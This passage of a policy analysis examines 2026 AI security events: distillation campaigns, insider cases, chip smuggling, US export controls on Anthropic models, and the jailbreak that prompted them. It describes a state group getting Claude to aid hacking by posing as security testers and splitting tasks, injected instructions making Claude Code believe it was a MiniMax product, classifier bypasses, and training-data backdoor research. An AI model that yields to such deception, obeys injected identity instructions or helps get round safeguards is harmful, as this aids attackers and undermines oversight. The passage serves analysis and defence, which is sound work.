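Most of the harm from the 2026 incidents was also reversible. Australian officials could repair the Medicare site, Hugging Face could replace the stolen keys, and nobody depended on HAWK yet. Other cyber harm lasts longer or is permanent. Patients can't make stolen medical records secret again, a power company may wait more than a year for a large transformer, and people can die when a hospital's computers fail.

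A defender of Ratcliffe could reply that past harm is the wrong measure. On 5 August 1945, nuclear weapons had not yet been used on anyone, but the scientists who watched the first test three weeks earlier knew what one would do to a city. AI developers themselves plan for very serious attacks. OpenAI considers three catastrophes that Astra might make easier: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of power, water or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks lists "devastating impact on critical power grids or banking systems" as an example of the worst kind.

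The reply is right that potential harm should count, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it was for the atomic bomb, because the 1945 test showed the whole explosion and tests of models have shown only some of the steps towards a disaster. The closest test to an attack on a power or water company is Cooling Tower, a simulation with no defenders, which the newer Mythos Preview completed in three runs out of ten. A real attacker would also have to stay hidden, understand the particular plant and do damage that its operators could not undo by hand, the way Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. None of these tests measured anything like a blackout lasting weeks, and OpenAI states the harm in its own banking scenario in dollars rather than lives.

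A model could also contribute to mass deaths by helping someone make a pathogen, although the word "digital" fits that poorly. Astra did better than most human experts at spotting errors in laboratory procedures, scoring 48% against a 36% threshold that OpenAI based on the experts' scores. But it fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests of whether a model could give an expert dangerous new help in designing a pathogen.

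Taken literally, the comparison with a nuclear weapon's destructive power goes well beyond what anyone has shown. It is much more plausible that attackers with a model could disable important systems faster than their owners could repair them. The models find flaws far faster than people fix them, and Astra built a working attack on a major browser in under two days. It is still unknown whether these abilities would be enough against a well-defended power company. In May, the AI Security Institute was building cyber ranges with active defenders to find out.

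## Theft and manipulation of American AI by rival states

If Ratcliffe's comparison is about national advantage, it depends on how long the United States can keep its lead in AI. Ratcliffe warned that adversaries "steal and manipulate" American advances, though he was speaking about technology in general and may not have meant frontier models. In 2026, most of the public evidence concerned rivals who copied AI models' abilities through customer access, and much less concerned spying inside the developers.

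### Copying the weights

The worst loss for an American company would be the theft of a model's weights. Even a very large model's weights fit on a few hard drives. An intruder or an employee who copied them could run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, and could retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The company could not stop the thief by closing an account. The thief would still need expensive chips to run the model, and the copy would become outdated as the company trained better models.

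None of the main American accusations of 2026 is that a foreign state copied the weights of a leading model. The nearest well-known case is a leak from 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody posted them online within about a week. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a government that had stolen weights would keep quiet about it and the company might not know. OpenAI took about two months to discover that its own agent had broken into the Australian Medicare site.

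### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends the stronger model many prompts, keeps the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. If the answers show each step of a programming task, the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. The company does not get the stronger model's weights, and it still needs a decent model to start from.

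Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that distillation is a normal technique, which AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objected to how three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, gained access to its Claude models. In February, it accused them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may have helped the accounts pass as ordinary customers.

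In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against people affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic said this was the largest distillation attack it had faced so far and that such attacks would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the letter in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, on 25 June. Ratcliffe spoke five days later, so distillation may be the kind of theft he had in mind. *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, from Tom's Hardware, reports 151 million training queries linked to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for the other three companies.

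The US government made its most detailed accusation in September, when the NSA, CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies got around regional restrictions by buying access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries, and that their software automatically switched to another path when an American company blocked one.

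The agencies also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. General customers could use Fable 5 for three days before the June restrictions and again after the government lifted them, so Moonshot probably got the data in one of those periods.

Some details in the advisory can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Those they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but their dates for the distillation would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

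These mistakes don't disprove the accusation. OpenAI supported it on 30 September by accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work is harder to accept. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect a lot of data without depending on it. Measuring how much distillation helped would require comparing the models with versions trained without the American data.

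The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Alibaba did not answer Global Times' request for comment in June. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

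### Insiders

A rival can also recruit a company's employees or place someone inside. Hiring an engineer is normally legal, even when the new employer is a foreign government. It becomes a crime if the engineer brings along trade secrets.

The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, is the best documented because it went to trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large models. Prosecutors said he put the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which made the copying harder to notice. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief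 technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. All fourteen convictions still stood when Ratcliffe spoke in June. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

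MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding's lawyer welcomed the ruling and that Ding is appealing the trade-secret convictions. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm. China Money Network still described him that month as convicted of economic espionage, although the judge had acquitted him of it two months earlier.

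Another case began in the autumn, after Ratcliffe made his comparison. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called the protection of American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why winning the AI race mattered to national security.

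Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, ABC News reported in *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). They also said a Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's family to fly out of the country after the arrest. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the official was a brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal.

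Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, and his trial is set for 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026, citing CNBC). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

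Both cases are therefore weaker evidence of state theft than the first official statements suggested. Saudi Arabia is also an American partner, so Ratcliffe's word "adversaries" does not describe it well.

### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI training chips to China. Smugglers typically buy the chips through a company that looks like an ordinary customer, then ship them through a third country or under a false description. The buyer can use the chips to train a rival model or run a stolen American one.

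In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty for their part in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips. The largest American training clusters have more than 100,000, so these chips alone would not have been enough to match one.

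In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in 2025. They did not charge the company, which said it was cooperating.

American policy on these chips has also changed. On the day the Justice Department announced the Hao Global case, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved customers in China, so a rival can now buy some of the same hardware legally.

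### American models in hostile operations

A foreign government can also use an American model without copying it, by opening an account and getting past the safeguards. The Commerce Department's June directive reflected a fear that foreign military intelligence would do this.

In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and said that the group succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude also reported finding passwords that did not work, which hindered the attackers. The Chinese government routinely denies sponsoring hacking.

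Anthropic has since also reported that Chinese military researchers used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, with Taiwan as the target, and to draft specifications for defending against torpedoes, according to Tom's Hardware.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by suspected state-sponsored groups. The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable than the models the government restricted in June. The only case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model was one of distillation, possibly the one the agencies attributed to Moonshot.

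This could mean that the stronger safeguards on Fable 5 worked and that few people had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, and both models were new. Either way, the known hostile operations did not need the most powerful models. Anthropic argues that the main danger is attackers working faster and against more targets at every stage of an attack, rather than AI-written exploits, and a cheaper model can often help with speed and scale.

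### What "manipulate" could cover

Ratcliffe did not define "manipulate" or give an example. Misusing a hosted model would fit the word, since the user deceives the company or the model into helping. In their advisory, the agencies describe an odd example in which MiniMax inserted instructions meant to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

He could also have meant corrupting the data that American companies use for training, much of which comes from the public internet. An attacker could publish documents that train a model to behave differently whenever a certain phrase appears. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 such documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. The largest model had 13 billion weights,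 far fewer than a frontier model. Gibberish is also much easier to teach, and to notice, than a hidden tendency to write insecure code.

A third possibility is that a rival influences what models tell their users. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Researchers in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* later put the rate at only 5% and found that it happened mostly on topics that reliable news sites had hardly covered. Such influence gives a rival an audience for propaganda, but does not give it the technology or slow the technology's development.

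### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of what models can do. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four months to fourteen. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If that pattern held, a Chinese company would match it in about November 2026, or as early as August 2026 or as late as June 2027 at the extremes of the range.

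The lead also depends on the task. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber security, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI is part of a government that wants customers to choose American models, but the agencies' September advisory also implies that the gap is real, since it describes distillation as an attempt to close it. Public tests may understate the lead, because American companies have not released some stronger models.

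A seven-month lead is much shorter than the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets still had to build reactors to make the plutonium. A rival that stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run them. The comparison with nuclear weapons as a source of lasting advantage is therefore weak, unless the lead can grow. It could grow if AI speeds up AI research enough, but the gap that Epoch measured had not widened steadily.

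### Which remedies fit which routes

Limiting who may use a hosted model makes distillation and misuse harder. But these limits work only if customers prove who they are, and Chinese companies had already used intermediaries to get around Anthropic's ban on them. Restricting a model to a short list of partners is more effective, but it also excludes others who might use the model to find and fix flaws.

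NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommended, as immediate steps, that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Changing the answers could harm a customer whom a company wrongly suspects, particularly if the customer relies on them without knowing they have been altered.

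None of this protects the weights, because even a model that the government keeps off the market is on the company's servers, where an intruder or a dishonest employee could copy it. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND recommended keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access and preparing for threats from employees. The same precautions would help against someone like Ding, who took documents rather than weights. Customs officers and the companies that sell chips are responsible for dealing with smuggling, and only the developers can check their training data for poisoned documents.

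## How the US government restricted frontier models in June 2026

If Ratcliffe's comparison is about state control, it means companies should need the government's consent before they release a frontier model. At the start of June 2026, the Trump administration officially opposed requiring consent. By the time Ratcliffe spoke, a Commerce Department order had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. No general rule required any of this, and officials dealt with each company separately, by letter and telephone.

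### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June. He had put off an earlier version, which would have created a voluntary system for reporting advanced releases, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber security. They also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, would decide which models exceeded the threshold.

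The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a company could ask whether a model it was still developing was covered. If it was, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump set no limit on how long the partners could have the model before the public did.

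Under a clause in the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. This prevents officials from citing that section as their authority for a licence, but it is not the ban on mandatory licensing that White House officials have treated it as. A later clause expressly preserves officials' powers under other laws. These include the Commerce Department's power over exports, which it used ten days later. Lawyers disagree about whether that power extends to AI models.

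In early June, the agencies had not yet set a threshold, and companies had no framework to join. Even so, officials had made it clear to Anthropic that its next release would be the first test of the order, according to several people who spoke to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

### The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

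On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to selected members of Project Glasswing. Fable 5's most important safeguards were classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

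Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made Fable 5's margin larger than that of any earlier model. If somebody gets past the classifiers only within this margin, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, the model should help only with tasks that are not very dangerous. A more serious jailbreak would unlock a particular harmful ability, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, would unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, but that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

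The government knew that Fable 5 was coming. Anthropic said that US officials, the AI Security Institute and private testers had taken part in thousands of hours of testing the safeguards for weaknesses before launch. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that officials had received several notices of the release and had not objected. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026) that the government had approved it. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and they differ on whether the government approved the release or only did not object to it.

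Some officials had lost confidence in Anthropic before it launched Fable 5, for reasons unrelated to the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a disagreement over who could use the earlier Mythos Preview. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, but the company then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

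*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House imposed the controls partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If the suspicion did matter, the Amazon report may have prompted the order without being the only reason for it.

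### The Amazon report

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and it sells access to Anthropic's models through AWS. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to prompt it that got past some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic what its researchers had found.

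The government learned of the finding on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Ratcliffe made his nuclear comparison at Amazon's summit on 30 June.

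At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. The NSA then reviewed Amazon's findings, and officials decided the evidence was strong enough to act on, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had imposed the controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

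These accounts conflict less than they seem to. By Anthropic's timing, more than four hours passed between that call and the Commerce Department's letter, which left time for a long argument. Both sides also say that Anthropic played down the jailbreak. Anthropic could have refused to withdraw the product that afternoon but been willing to repair it, and officials who thought the danger was urgent may have understood this as a refusal to do either.

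### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter can take effect on arrival, while a rule for a whole industry usually takes months to publish.

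Lutnick justified the restrictions by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters. News Times (2026), a Nigerian outlet carrying a Bloomberg report, says that he gave no basis for them. Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern helps to explain the difference. Lutnick seems to have named a danger without giving evidence for it.

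The licence requirement covered foreign nationals, but in effect it cut off everyone. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Under the letter, a French programmer working in San Francisco counted as a foreign user, just like one in Paris. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic needed to know each user's nationality and had no reliable way to check it in real time. The rule also applied to the company's own foreign employees.

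By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for all users and left its other models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

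Early reports left it unclear whether the government had wanted a complete shutdown. Albergotti wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models, which suggests that Lutnick's order was milder than the company's response. But a US official later told Axios that Amodei had called Lutnick that night, after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick had replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

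If the official is right, the restriction on foreigners was meant to take the models off the market. The June controls would then be much stronger evidence of state control over release than the letter's wording suggests. The official was speaking for the government and had no obvious reason to make the order sound harsher than it was.

### Tests of what Amazon had found

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and gave the same work to other models. Anthropic said that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. They were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and five older Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the group.

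Anthropic concluded that nothing Amazon's researchers got from the bypass depended on Mythos-level abilities. It called the behaviour borderline and said it was routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked only because of the safety margin. If a Chinese model could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 could not have kept that ability from China.

Anthropic chose the models, ran the tests and had a great deal to gain from the result, but some outside experts agreed with it. The company gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the kinds of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. On her company's website, she argued for lifting the controls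 so that defenders could find and fix flaws faster. On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to lift them.

Officials described a much more serious failure than Anthropic did. According to Fox Business, their position was that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The article offers no test result to support this claim, and Anthropic's comparison contradicts it, at least for the examples in Amazon's report.

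The government had a better argument that did not depend on that claim. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. Haiku 4.5 could reproduce a simple exploit but little beyond that. Fable 5 could do the same task and also had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. After learning that one safeguard had failed on a minor task, an official could reasonably worry that another would fail on a more dangerous one.

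Anthropic's tests don't resolve that worry, because they measured only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. It is encouraging that thousands of hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, but far more people were trying to break Fable 5 once it was public. Whether the risk justified an immediate shutdown depends on how likely a worse jailbreak was, and neither side published an estimate.

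### Selected users regain Mythos 5

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By 16 June the talks had stalled with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. Co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists, and the NSA, the Treasury, the White House's technology and cyber offices and CAISI also took part. The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic had come to prove it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and it had to make more.

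On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list of partners contained more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Earlier that month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Foreign partners still had no access, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

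The new letter replaced the nationality test with a list of approved organisations. Foreigners who worked for approved American companies could now use Mythos 5, as could Anthropic's foreign employees, but Americans whose companies were not on the list could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Access now depended on whether the government trusted a particular organisation, which is closer to licensing than to an ordinary export control aimed at hostile countries.

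Users got Mythos 5 back before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials were relying mainly on who the users were. A power company with a known address and a security team is easier to trust with a dangerous model than millions of unknown customers are with a safer version of it. Anthropic had followed the same reasoning in April, when it first gave Mythos Preview to a small group.

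### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model ready during these talks. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In Anthropic's case, the government had acted three days after the launch.

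OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI had told officials their names. Axios reports that the government had approved them. OpenAI presented the limit as a short-term step to reach a wide release sooner. It said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

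OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, below its "Critical" level for cyber ability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. But on ExploitBench, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. The administration official who spoke to Axios in June had said that anything at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the government, and officials could plausibly have put GPT-5.6 Sol in that group.

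OpenAI called its decision voluntary (Fortune, 2026), and it had received no letter like Anthropic's. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had argued with officials for an afternoon and lost its two best products that night. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios at the time that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI had good reason to expect that refusing would harm it, even if nobody threatened it.

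CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI's side described these dealings as a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and the company resolved them (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. OpenAI formally needed no permission, but Anthropic had needed a licence for 18 days. The official's statement also leaves out that the White House had asked OpenAI to hold the model back.

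### The withdrawal of the controls

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on the evening of 30 June, hours after Ratcliffe's speech. Miller (2026) reported this at 8:31 p.m. in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to customers around the world the next day. The dates below show who could use each model.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
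|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| Night of 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations | Selected partners |
| 9 July | General public | Selected partners | General public |

The public therefore could not use any of the three models when Ratcliffe spoke. But the strictest period was over, since the government had already let some organisations use Mythos 5 again and was a few hours from relaxing its restrictions on Fable 5. He may have known that this decision was close. If so, he was either defending a policy that the government was about to relax or not talking about the restrictions at all.

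The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. CyberScoop, a trade publication, gave the figure as 99.9% in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, but Anthropic's announcement does not support that much precision.

A block rate of 99% is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said that when an attempt isn't blocked, the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company also watches for patterns of misuse, which should catch some people who try repeatedly. The 99% figure measures only how well the classifier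 blocks this technique, not how well it would block a new one.

The classifier also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, and send them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company did not say how far the rate had risen from the "less than 5%" of sessions it had announced at launch. It promised to reduce the false alarms. The next version, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September with adjusted safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

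Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the US official's statement that CAISI had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong in general but still wanted a better fix for the Amazon technique. Both accounts of CAISI's view come from parties to the dispute.

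Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that he kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

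Anthropic published its own list of four commitments:

- Early access: the government can test new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's staff will work alongside the testers.
- Information sharing: Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
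- Joint research: Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for its tests.
- A common standard: Anthropic will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Much of this resembles the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409, and Anthropic said that some of it continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. But Lutnick could now impose a new licence requirement if Anthropic broke a promise, while the framework remained voluntary for other companies.

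The remedy, a better classifier, addresses the government's fear of hacking better than its other stated fears. Lutnick's original letter was about foreign military intelligence services. The classifier makes it harder for their officers, like anyone else, to get help with hacking from Fable 5, but it does nothing to identify them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear how Anthropic had dealt with access by foreign nationals. The classifier also does little against distillation, since a rival company can learn a great deal from answers about ordinary programming. Three months later, American agencies accused Moonshot of training a model on data from Fable 5.

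Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the withdrawal but said on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the bureau that had stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was also letting companies sell powerful AI chips to China. CyberScoop reported his comments.

Government influence over Mythos 5 also outlasted the formal controls. On 30 June, the day Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model, the company said it was still coordinating with the government before restoring access for the rest of its American and foreign Glasswing partners.

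## The legal basis of the restrictions and the rules that followed

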